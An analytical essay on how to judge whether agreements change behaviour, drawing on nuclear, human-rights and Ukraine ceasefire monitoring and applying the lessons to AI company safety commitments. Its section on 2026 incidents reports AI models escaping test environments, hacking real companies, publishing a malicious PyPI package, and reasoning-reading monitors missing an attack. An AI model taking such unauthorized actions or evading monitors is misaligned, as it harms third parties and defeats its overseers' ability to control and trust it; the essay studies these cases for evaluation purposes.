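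Evaluators of AI agreements face the same choice of starting date. For example, Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments, so the starting date determines whether it counts as a change. It is safest to choose an early and a late date before seeing the results, and to publish both answers.

### Nuclear weapons: a rare outcome and reluctant states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear powers and commits all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. But India, Israel and Pakistan, which all built nuclear weapons, never joined. If the states that most want nuclear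 weapons stay out, members will have a good record whether or not the treaty restrains them.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the second essay in the same CSIS series, reviews 13 earlier statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven had mixed results or found no significant link. The essay describes three types of member. Some governments never wanted the bomb and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted it but joined under pressure from allies, or to get civilian nuclear technology, and then found a weapons program too risky. In the third type, a later government regretted that its predecessor had joined but found it hard to leave without alarming other countries. Iran's revolutionary government, which inherited the Shah's ratification, may be an example. The treaty constrains only the second and third types, but all three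 have reason to claim they never wanted the bomb.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as one observation and matched observations inside the treaty with similar ones outside it. The matching accounted for how likely each country was to join, which they estimated partly from its preferences, building on the idea behind Lupu's scale of treaty memberships. In the matched data, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

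So we would expect about 67 of every 1,000 country-years outside the treaty to have a weapons program, compared with 11 of every 1,000 inside it. The comparison is valid only if the matched countries would have been equally interested in nuclear weapons without the treaty, and if historians have found the programs, which governments keep secret. Because programs are so rare, one more discovery could change the result a lot. If historians found another secret program in a member state, lasting ten years, the figure inside the treaty would rise from 11 to 21, and the treaty's apparent advantage would drop from a factor of nearly six to about three.

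#### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Matching can't balance differences that nobody has measured, but researchers can use sensitivity testing to work out how large such a difference would have to be to erase their result. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning in 1959 to argue against the suggestion that some hidden trait made people both smoke and get lung cancer.

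Suppose the NPT did nothing, and the whole gap came from a secret interest in nuclear weapons that the matching missed. To give this explanation its best chance, suppose also that countries without the interest never pursue weapons. If interested countries pursue them in 10% of years, then:

- outside the treaty, 66.5% of country-years would have to be ones with the secret interest, because 66.5% × 10% = 6.65%
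- inside the treaty, only 11.4% would, because 11.4% × 10% = 1.14%

Among countries matched on everything the researchers measured, the secret interest would have to be nearly six times as common outside the treaty as inside it. This ratio doesn't depend on the 10% figure. If countries without the interest sometimes pursued weapons too, the ratio would have to be even higher.

Whether that is believable is a matter of judgment, but comparing it with a measured factor helps. If having a hostile neighbour, one of the better-known reasons for wanting nuclear weapons, were twice as common among countries outside the treaty before matching, a hidden factor would need to be about three times as lopsided to explain the result. Fuhrmann and Lupu ran their own sensitivity tests, and according to the CSIS essay, an omitted factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The essay nonetheless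 suggests that the question may be impossible to settle statistically, because governments that want nuclear weapons hide the information researchers need.

That seems too pessimistic about the direction of the effect, but roughly right about its size. A hidden interest in the bomb could explain the whole sixfold gap, since three of the best-known non-members did build one, but it would have to be spread very unevenly among countries that otherwise looked alike. It would not be surprising if hidden interest explained half the gap.

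Small effects are much easier to explain by hidden differences between those who sign and those who don't. Suppose signatories of an AI agreement had half as many serious incidents as comparable companies. Differences in how careful the companies already were could explain all of that if careless companies were twice as common outside the agreement, which most people would find plausible.

The comparison between members and non-members also leaves out any effect the NPT had on both. If the treaty made nuclear technology harder to buy everywhere, or gave a country's neighbours less reason to arm, non-members may also have pursued weapons less often than they would have without it. The gap Fuhrmann and Lupu found would then underestimate the treaty's total effect.

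### Human rights: looking for an effect in the right place

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN adopted in 1966, protects freedom of speech, assembly and religion and prohibits torture and arbitrary killing. No international body can force a government to honor it. Lupu's *Best Evidence*, a second study from 2013, argues that independent domestic courts can provide some enforcement, but only if someone can prove a violation to them.

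Whether a violation can be proved in court depends on how hard it is to get evidence the court will accept and how strong that evidence must be. A government that closes a newspaper or bans a march usually leaves a written order that the people it silenced can take to court. Torture happens in a cell, where the only witnesses may be the victim and the guards, and a criminal conviction requires a high standard of proof. Lupu therefore expected the covenant to improve respect for rights such as free speech but to do little about torture, killings and disappearances.

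This expectation makes it possible to test the covenant in a way that a single average can't. A government that ratified only because it already meant to behave better should improve on both kinds of rights. The reasoning amounts to a second subtraction:

effect on easily proved rights = members' advantage on easily proved rights − members' advantage on hard-to-prove rights

Suppose members score 12 points better than similar non-members on free speech and 4 points better on torture. If good intentions add 4 points on each, the covenant accounts for the other 8 on free speech. This assumes that good intentions help equally with both kinds of rights, and that the covenant does nothing for the hard-to-prove kind, in this case torture.

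As predicted, Lupu found that members of the covenant respected the freedoms of speech, association, assembly and religion more than comparable non-members, but he found no significant improvement in abuses that are hard to prove. This pattern is better evidence of a real effect than a general improvement would have been, because it is harder to explain by selection alone and Lupu had a reason to expect it.

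The subtraction could still mislead. A government may be willing to let people march but unwilling to stop torturing its opponents, and the subtraction would then attribute to the covenant a difference that came from the government's intentions. Ratification may also bring in more investigators, so that recorded torture rises while actual torture falls. The covenant would then seem to have failed on exactly the rights where Lupu expected no effect.

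We can make the same kind of prediction for the Accord. Anyone can establish whether a company has hired an external auditor, but it is very hard for an outsider to prove that a model entered a system "in unintended ways". If the Accord works only through what outsiders can prove, we should see changes in auditors and committees but little change in how thoroughly companies test models internally. If companies improve about equally on both, they were probably improving anyway, perhaps because of the incidents that led to the Accord. The prediction is weaker for the Accord because Lupu's mechanism depends on courts, and the Accord gives nobody a case to bring. Journalists and customers would have to take the courts' place.

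### Comparing the methods

All three cases use countries that stayed out as a comparison. When nearly every country joins, there may be no usable comparison group, and researchers have to rely on the members' own records. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* did this with interrupted time series, the method used for the local truces in Syria, and with forecasts of what smoking would have been without the treaty. Global cigarette consumption was already falling when countries adopted the convention in 2003, and the rate of decline did not change significantly afterwards. A large worldwide effect is therefore unlikely, though losses in some countries could have cancelled out gains in others.

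Each method answers a slightly different question, so two of them can disagree about the same agreement without either being wrong.

| Method | Question it answers | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Did signatories change more than non-signatories over the same period? | The same measure for both groups, for several years before and after | Wrong if the groups would have moved apart anyway; sensitive to the start date |
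| Matching | Did signatories behave differently from non-signatories that looked the same beforehand? | Many non-signatories, and good records of what led parties to sign | Cannot balance differences that nobody measured |
| Sensitivity testing | How large would a hidden difference have to be to erase the result? | An estimate from another method | Gives a threshold; people still have to judge whether a difference that large is plausible |
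| Predicted pattern | Did behavior improve most where the agreement should have had most force? | Several kinds of behavior, and a prediction made before seeing the results | Willing parties may be willing only on the easier promises |
| Interrupted time series | Did the signatories' own trend change when the agreement began? | A long, consistent record of the signatories | Credits the agreement with anything else that happened at the same time |
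| Pooling many studies | Do agreements of this kind usually work, and which designs do better? | Dozens of existing evaluations | Mixes easy and hard problems, and inherits the flaws of the studies it pools |

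## What do counts of violations miss?

The methods in the previous section all depend on some record of what signatories did, and a violation enters a record only if somebody notices it. The share of real violations that monitoring finds is called the detection rate, so:

recorded violations = real violations × detection rate

Suppose signatories commit 100 violations in the year before an AI safety agreement, and their monitoring detects and records 30 of them. The agreement then cuts actual violations to 60 and brings in auditors, who raise the detection rate from 30% to 80%, so 48 are recorded. Actual violations fell by 40% while recorded violations rose by 60%, and an evaluator who relied on the record would wrongly conclude that the agreement had done harm.

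The count can also fall while violations rise. If violations double from 100 to 200 but monitors lose access and the share they find drops from 30% to 10%, the count falls from 30 to 20.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories doesn't remove the problem, because agreements often bring new monitoring. If nothing changes at the non-signatories, difference-in-differences will attribute all 18 extra recorded violations in the first example to the agreement.

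### Counting gunfire in eastern Ukraine

Unarmed civilian monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) watched the front line between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists from 2014 to 2022. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025) reports that they documented more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations between 2016 and 2021. The Minsk agreements, which set up the ceasefire, never defined a violation, so the monitors counted what they saw and heard. OstroV's *OSCE SMM records almost 49 thousand facts of violations in Donbas* (2021) breaks down one year's total, which counts a flare the same as a shell, into 13,975 explosions, 9,316 projectiles in flight, at least 25,005 bursts of fire, 265 muzzle flashes and 188 illumination flares.

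On 22 July 2020 negotiators agreed on extra measures to strengthen the truce, and these took effect on 27 July. The monitors recorded 8,094 violations in the two weeks before that date and 256 in the two weeks after, with most of the 256 on two days, according to a status report from the OSCE (2020). In its daily report of 6 August, the OSCE (2020) announced the first reporting period with no recorded violations since systematic counting began. Kyiv Post gives the daily average for 2020 as 623 before the measures and 33 after.

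The monitors had fewer people in the field that year because of the pandemic, so weaker detection could explain part of the drop. Patrols in eastern Ukraine fell by 26% between the first and second halves of 2020, from 6,926 to 5,112, according to the OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021). But if detection had fallen by the same proportion, the average would have gone from 623 recorded violations a day to about 460. For it to fall to 33, the monitors would have had to miss about 95% of the violations they would previously have recorded. The timing doesn't fit either, because the mission began cutting patrols in March, and its staff were returning to separatist areas in the second half of July, when recorded violations fell sharply.

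Casualties are a check that doesn't depend on counting shots. In the OSCE's *Political will can yield concrete results on the ground* (2020), the mission's chief monitor reported on 8 October that shelling and small-arms fire had killed or injured no civilians since 27 July, though mines still did. Monitors are less likely to overlook a wounded civilian than a burst of fire at night, so the shooting did fall by a lot.

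The daily rate did not stay that low. OstroV's total of 48,749 violations covers just over a year from 27 July 2020, or about 130 a day. The first five months averaged 33 a day, so the average for 2021 up to early August must have been closer to 200. By December 2021 the monitors were recording about five times as many violations a day as a year earlier.

Some changes in violation counts had little to do with the truce. On 28 January 2021, OSCE monitors recorded 464 violations and attributed most of them to a live-fire exercise, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM's freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021). That day accounted for more than a quarter of the two-week total and more than half of the 76% increase over the previous two weeks.

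#### What the monitors could not see

The monitors worked mainly in daylight and within their own line of sight, and they kept away from mined roads. *Technological Innovation in the OSCE* (Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, 2020) describes how the mission tried to fill these gaps with drones, satellite images, acoustic sensors and 24 camera systems. The parties shot at the drones and jammed them, and somebody used a laser to blind a camera. Losses and contract problems grounded the long-range drones, the only ones with infrared sensors, for more than 18 months until March 2018. The share of violations that the mission detected therefore rose and fell for reasons unrelated to the amount of firing, which makes the annual totals hard to compare.

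Either party could lower its recorded violations by firing less or by keeping the monitors away. About 93% of the restrictions on the monitors' movement in the second half of 2020 occurred in areas outside government control. The count of restrictions, like the count of gunfire, can fall without any improvement in behavior. It fell from 659 in the first half of 2020 to 193 in the second, but the OSCE warned against reading the drop as better cooperation, because the monitors were making fewer trips to places where they were usually turned back. In southern Donetsk, recorded denials of access fell from 153 to 41 even though the area stayed largely closed.

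Better detection doesn't necessarily improve behavior. *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* (The Loop) reports that drones let monitors see at night and into closed areas, but concludes that closer monitoring did not necessarily bring more compliance. Charap and colleagues and Verjee (2022) both argue that the monitoring was weak partly because the mission could not assign blame.

### When the standard tightens

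A count can also change because monitors change what they count as a violation. Human rights researchers had this problem when they scored countries using annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. The scores suggested that governments tortured, killed and imprisoned people for their politics about as much in 2010 as in the late 1970s.

In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argues that governments improved while the reports became stricter. Monitors looked harder for abuse, gained access to more places, and classified more acts as abuse, so a government that behaved the same way for thirty years would have looked worse over time. During the 1960s and early 1970s, for example, Guatemalan state agents frequently made opponents disappear, but Amnesty did not document this until 1976 because its work had focused on political prisoners. In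 1999, the European Court of Human Rights said that it could in future classify as torture some acts that it had previously called only inhuman and degrading.

His model treats a country's real respect for rights as something nobody observes directly, and estimates it from many imperfect records at once. In simplified form, the chance that a report describes torture as frequent is:

P(report describes frequent torture) = F(α − βθ)

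Here θ is the country's real respect for rights in that year, α is the strictness of the reports, β is how closely the reports follow θ, and F turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If α and θ are both 0 and β is 1, the chance is 50%. If the country improves and the reports become stricter, so that θ and α both rise to 1, the chance is still 50%. Older models kept α the same in every year, so unchanged scores implied unchanged conduct. Fariss lets α vary from year to year for the scores based on annual reports.

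The model needs a consistent point of comparison to distinguish stricter reports from worse government, so Fariss uses records of specific events such as genocides and mass killings. Researchers update these records as new evidence appears, so a massacre from 1980 that comes to light in 1995 is added to the record for 1980, but nobody revises the annual reports. If large-scale killing declines over the decades while reports of torture stay level, the model's estimates imply that the reports have become stricter. By these estimates, respect for rights has improved, and countries that ratified the UN Convention Against Torture tend to have better practices. Earlier research had found the opposite. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) presents further evidence that ratifying human rights treaties goes with better conduct after accounting for the changing standard.

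The correction depends on the assumption that the event records measure the same underlying thing as the reports, but the event records concentrate on the worst abuses. If a government stopped massacring its opponents and tortured them in secret instead, the data would show fewer mass killings and just as much torture, and the model would treat part of the difference as stricter reporting. Fariss is probably right that reporting standards tightened, since he has direct examples, but it is less certain how much of the apparent stagnation this explains.

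### Estimating what nobody found

A single list of incidents can't show how many it left out, but two lists made separately can give an idea. Suppose a company logs 40 incidents in a year and an external auditor finds 30, of which 20 are also in the company's log. The company had caught 20 of the auditor's 30, or two-thirds. If it catches two-thirds of all incidents, its 40 must be two-thirds of 60:

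estimated total = company's count × auditor's count ÷ incidents on both lists = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so about 10 are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release a first catch, then count the marked fish in a second.

The arithmetic assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If the company and the auditor tend to miss the same cases, the estimate is too low. For example, if there were really 100 incidents but 40 left no trace in the logs that both of them read, the two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 60. If the auditor deliberately searches where the company has not, the lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. An overlap of only 10 would give a total of 120.

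For ceasefires, sensors could provide a second list of violations. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit*, by Dando, Egeland and Schutte, proposes using sensors that pick up small vibrations in the earth and air, and that work at night and far behind the front. Comparing their records with those of human monitors should give a fairly good estimate of artillery fire. The comparison would be much less informative about rifle fire, which distant sensors and daytime patrols could both easily miss.

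Public databases of AI incidents can't serve as the second list if they copy from the first. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes cases that Anthropic had found and announced. If a company discloses four incidents and a database lists the same four, the formula gives 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, whatever the true number.

### Activity that moves elsewhere

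Even a complete count can mislead if it covers only part of what the parties do. Displacement is restrained activity that moves to another place, time, actor or form. For example, a truce in one district might cut deaths there from 50 a month to 10, while one side sends the troops it no longer needs to the next district, where deaths rise from 30 to 55. The truce would save 15 lives a month overall, but a count limited to the first district would show 40. A study of local truces, like the one on Syria, therefore has to look at neighboring districts too. Using them as the comparison group makes the error worse, because it adds their increase in deaths to the truce's apparent success.

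Fighting can also shift from one period to another. Friedrich and Mackiewicz argue that the Minsk agreements let Russia consolidate its hold on Crimea and its support for the separatists, and one of their interviewees said that Russia often stepped up attacks just before negotiating sessions. Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, goes further in *Russia's Strategic Exploitation of Military Pauses in Ukraine*, which concludes that Moscow systematically used ceasefires to rebuild its forces for larger offensives. It draws partly on a survey of 26 Ukrainian service members, who are not neutral and could see only one side of the line. But the general worry is reasonable. The monitors recorded their lowest levels of violence in the months after July 2020, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Counts of violations don't include an army assembling across the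 border. The invasion shows that the quiet was a poor guide to Russia's intentions, but not that the truce made things worse, since Russia might have assembled its army without one.

AI developers have several similar ways to move work out of view:

- A company that promises to test models before release can keep its strongest model for its own staff. Three of the four attacks on outside systems that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved models it later released, but one involved a research model it never intended to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how it covers unreleased models, which many agreements do not mention.
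- Work can pass to a firm that signed nothing. The faulty test environments in Anthropic's cases belonged to Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic was not using Irregular to dodge an agreement, but the cases show how easily the risky part of the work can happen under someone else's roof.
- If an agreement limits very large training runs, developers can spread the training over many small data centers or put their effort into better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that both will be practical when they assess whether inspectors could enforce a limit.

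So far these are predictions about what agreements might cause. To test them, an evaluator would have to count incidents across all of a company's models and contractors, including those the agreement doesn't cover, and check whether incidents rise among the uncovered ones when they fall among the covered ones.

### Worse behavior or better searching? The AI incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic started searching its own records two days later, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Within a day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached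 the internet.

All three began as hacking exercises against fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding with Irregular, they did. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. In the third, the research model broke into a company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

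More cases followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in a separate test, in which testers had deliberately given it internet access. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta had confirmed a case. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

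These disclosures surged in the summer of 2026 largely because OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for cases. One of Anthropic's four cases had happened in January and the next earliest in April, months before the company knew about them. Nobody else had raised the alarm about its first three cases, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had noticed nothing. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package, so an outside record of that attack existed, but the record didn't identify an AI model as the author.

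Anthropic's first scan also overlooked a set of transcripts that had internet access, and the company found the fourth case in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. So the first scan caught at most three of the four incidents in the period it was meant to cover. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

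Finding the same four cases twice is reassuring, but the two scans were not independent, because the same company ran both and relied on AI to search. Anthropic also tested newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was happening. An auditor using similar monitors would probably miss the same kind of case, and the two-list estimate would then be too low.

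The classification changed too, much as it did in Fariss's human rights reports. In July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well the models' behavior matches what their makers intend). By September, after studying the transcripts more closely, it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet. A count of "misalignment incidents" would have risen from zero to three even though the models had done nothing new.

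None of this rules out that the models' behavior also got worse. Giving several models the same test is a fairer check, because detection stays the same. Anthropic rebuilt a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. This is good evidence that behavior improved between those models, though Anthropic warns that before acting, the newer ones always said, correctly, that they thought the environment was simulated. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, with Mythos 5 as an outlier.

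Counts of violations also depend on the number of opportunities. The first scan's three incidents came from six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. If a company doubles its hacking tests, it should expect roughly twice as many incidents even if its models behave the same. Many of the 141,006 runs may have had no way out, so the rate among runs that did could be much higher.

The rise in disclosures in the summer of 2026 therefore mostly reflects more searching and more willingness to publish. The incidents were real and serious, but the disclosures can't show whether escapes were becoming more common. Better microphones can't recover a shell that nobody heard in 2016, but a company that keeps its transcripts can run this year's detector over last year's tests to get a baseline measured the same way as later counts.

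### What METR saw and the public did not

A company may detect an incident and keep it to itself, so a public count involves one more step:

public count = real incidents × detection rate × share disclosed

If there were 60 incidents, the company found 80% of them and published a quarter of those, the public would hear of 12.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's methods and doubted that they would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think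 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That finding shows that the public record leans in one direction on a point outsiders can't check. The reviewers could say which way the withheld examples pointed, but readers have to trust them on how far. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its methodology in response to the company's comments. The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the report, so they would not have seen any incident that Anthropic's monitors missed or its staff chose not to write down.

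METR's access has since grown. From October 2026, six of its staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive non-public data and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that material was missing and whether it mattered to the conclusions, much as if the OSCE could publish a list of the checkpoints that turned its monitors back.

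The change in access makes the 2026 Accord harder to judge. It began about two weeks after the signing, so METR may well find more problems at Anthropic in 2027 than anyone found before September 2026, even if the company's models behave better. Anthropic had also been discussing an independent review with METR in July, before the Accord existed, so the Accord didn't necessarily cause any extra detection. Other companies' figures will not be comparable until someone examines those companies with similar access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step towards that. The pilot study covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and a single evaluator looked at all four companies over the same month.

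### Which promises can outsiders check?

Harack and colleagues asked how well states could verify various kinds of AI agreement, both today and after five years of serious work. They assumed that verification would be hard, for example because states use AI for secret military work. States can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. They could also verify agreements to share chips or knowledge, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse. States cannot yet verify rules about what a data center computes, but Harack and colleagues expect that they could within five years. One scheme would need special verification hardware in the data centers, plus a jointly checked facility that could confirm what a computation did without revealing its secrets. Even after five years of work, detailed limits on AI in weapons would remain very hard to check.

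Company pledges vary just as widely. The table sorts the main kinds by how far an outsider could confirm them at the end of 2026.

| Promise | Can outsiders check it? | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or a report on each model | Yes, by reading it | Whether staff follow it |
| Hire an auditor and set up a board committee | Largely, if the company names them | Whether the auditor sees the important systems |
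| Test models before release | Partly, through an auditor with access to test records | Tests the auditor never hears about, and models kept for internal use |
| Report serious incidents | Partly, by comparing the company's list with an independent one | Incidents that both lists miss |
| Keep training below a computing limit | Not reliably | Training spread over many small sites |
| Withhold a model whose risks are unmanageable | Hardly at all | The company itself judges whether the risks are manageable |

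The promises that are easiest to check are also the ones furthest from the harm, and violations of the rest can stay hidden for years, as they have under weapons treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons although it belonged to the treaty that bans them. The treaty has no formal inspections, and the program stayed hidden until defectors exposed it. Inspections help, especially when inspectors choose sites at random, but they are not enough by themselves. Iran was subject to nuclear inspections when an opposition group revealed its secret program in 2002, and inspectors found that it had broken its obligations only after that. In both cases the people who exposed the violation had inside information. Employees could also expose violations at an AI company, where they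 may be the only people who know that a test never happened or that a stronger model is already in use.

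## Have AI companies kept the commitments they signed?

AI companies have partly kept their commitments. The largest developers have published evidence that they did most of what they promised the White House in 2023, while most of the other signatories have published much less. Ten of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul produced a safety framework on time, but two of the best-known frameworks have since become less strict. The first deadlines under the 2026 Accord fall at the end of December. This evidence is about compliance and doesn't show what effect the commitments had.

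### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen signatories. The eight commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the promise to protect unreleased model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them.

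A company earned a point on an indicator if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. The researchers read company blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. Coin tosses would agree about half the time, so the scoring left a good deal of room for judgment. The whole team then settled the disagreements. Wang and colleagues blame these largely on the vague wording of the commitments.

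The average score was 52%. (Other versions of the abstract give 53% or 54%, but the published company scores average 52.5%.)

| Company | Signed | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% |
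| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 each | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% |

The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes technical reports partly to help its members meet such commitments.

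Scores varied as much between promises as between companies. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no company meeting more than two of the three indicators, the average could not exceed 21%.) Weak security matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But a zero means that the company published nothing convincing about its security, which is much less alarming than having none.

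### Why silence counts as failure

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept that a company could be keeping the other seven in private, but they score public evidence anyway because the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. They also consider this fairer than relying on leaks or press coverage, since each company controls what it publishes and therefore its own score. Finally, they think most companies could disclose more without harming their security, reputation or profits.

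The last reason is weakest for model weights, since a detailed description of the security measures gives some help to anyone trying to steal them. Even there, at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is possible. The choice is reasonable if the aim is to find out what the public can verify. But it means the score can't distinguish a company that broke a promise from one that kept it without publishing evidence.

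Some of the points were generous, so real compliance could be lower than the scores. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, although eight of the sixteen made no models that produce either. Leaving out the 32 points those eight received would lower the overall average from 52.5% to about 49%. Scoring was stricter on model weights, where companies that mostly don't develop models still got zero. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

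A lost point doesn't necessarily mean a company broke a promise either. The first seven companies made promises only about models more powerful than any available in July 2023. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best. A company that released nothing above its threshold may have had few obligations, but the researchers still scored its flagship model.

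By the end of 2024, seventeen months had passed since the first group signed, fifteen since the second and only five since Apple, which probably explains part of Apple's score. The two-month gap between the first two groups can't explain much of the difference in their average scores, which were 69% and about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments before signing.

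The study can't show whether signing made any difference. The AI search looked for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so a practice that began that spring, before anyone signed, could earn a point. The researchers also scored only companies that had signed.

Yes-or-no scoring also leaves out how well a company kept a commitment. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told the AI newsletter Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, but the reward programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models altogether,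 according to Transformer. Wang and colleagues nonetheless gave OpenAI both points for its reward program. OpenAI may have widened the program in the second half of 2024, or the two assessments may have applied different standards.

### Seoul: a document by a date

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Ten of the original sixteen met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, and the South Korean company Naver published one in June 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, within days of the summit.

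That rush suggests the deadline affected at least the timing, though it may not have done much for quality. xAI's document was a draft that applied only to future models. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months but took six.

IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were missing from METR's list of published frameworks. Some of them might get credit under a more generous count for general statements about responsible AI, but the companies agreed in Seoul to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. In December 2025 METR's list had twelve companies, including the same ten original signatories. The other two, Nvidia and the start-up Magic, joined the commitments later.

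From 2026 onwards, counts of companies with safety frameworks are weaker evidence about the effect of the Seoul commitments. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that does so now may be doing it because of the law.

Publishing a framework is easier than following it, and there are few clear cases of a company failing to follow one. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy required, a minor violation. Google's case is less clear. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul text sets no deadline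 for reporting on a new model, so both sides could defend their reading.

### When a company rewrites its own promise

The companies can change their own frameworks. Some changes add obligations, as when Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The more controversial changes removed earlier promises or added conditions to them.

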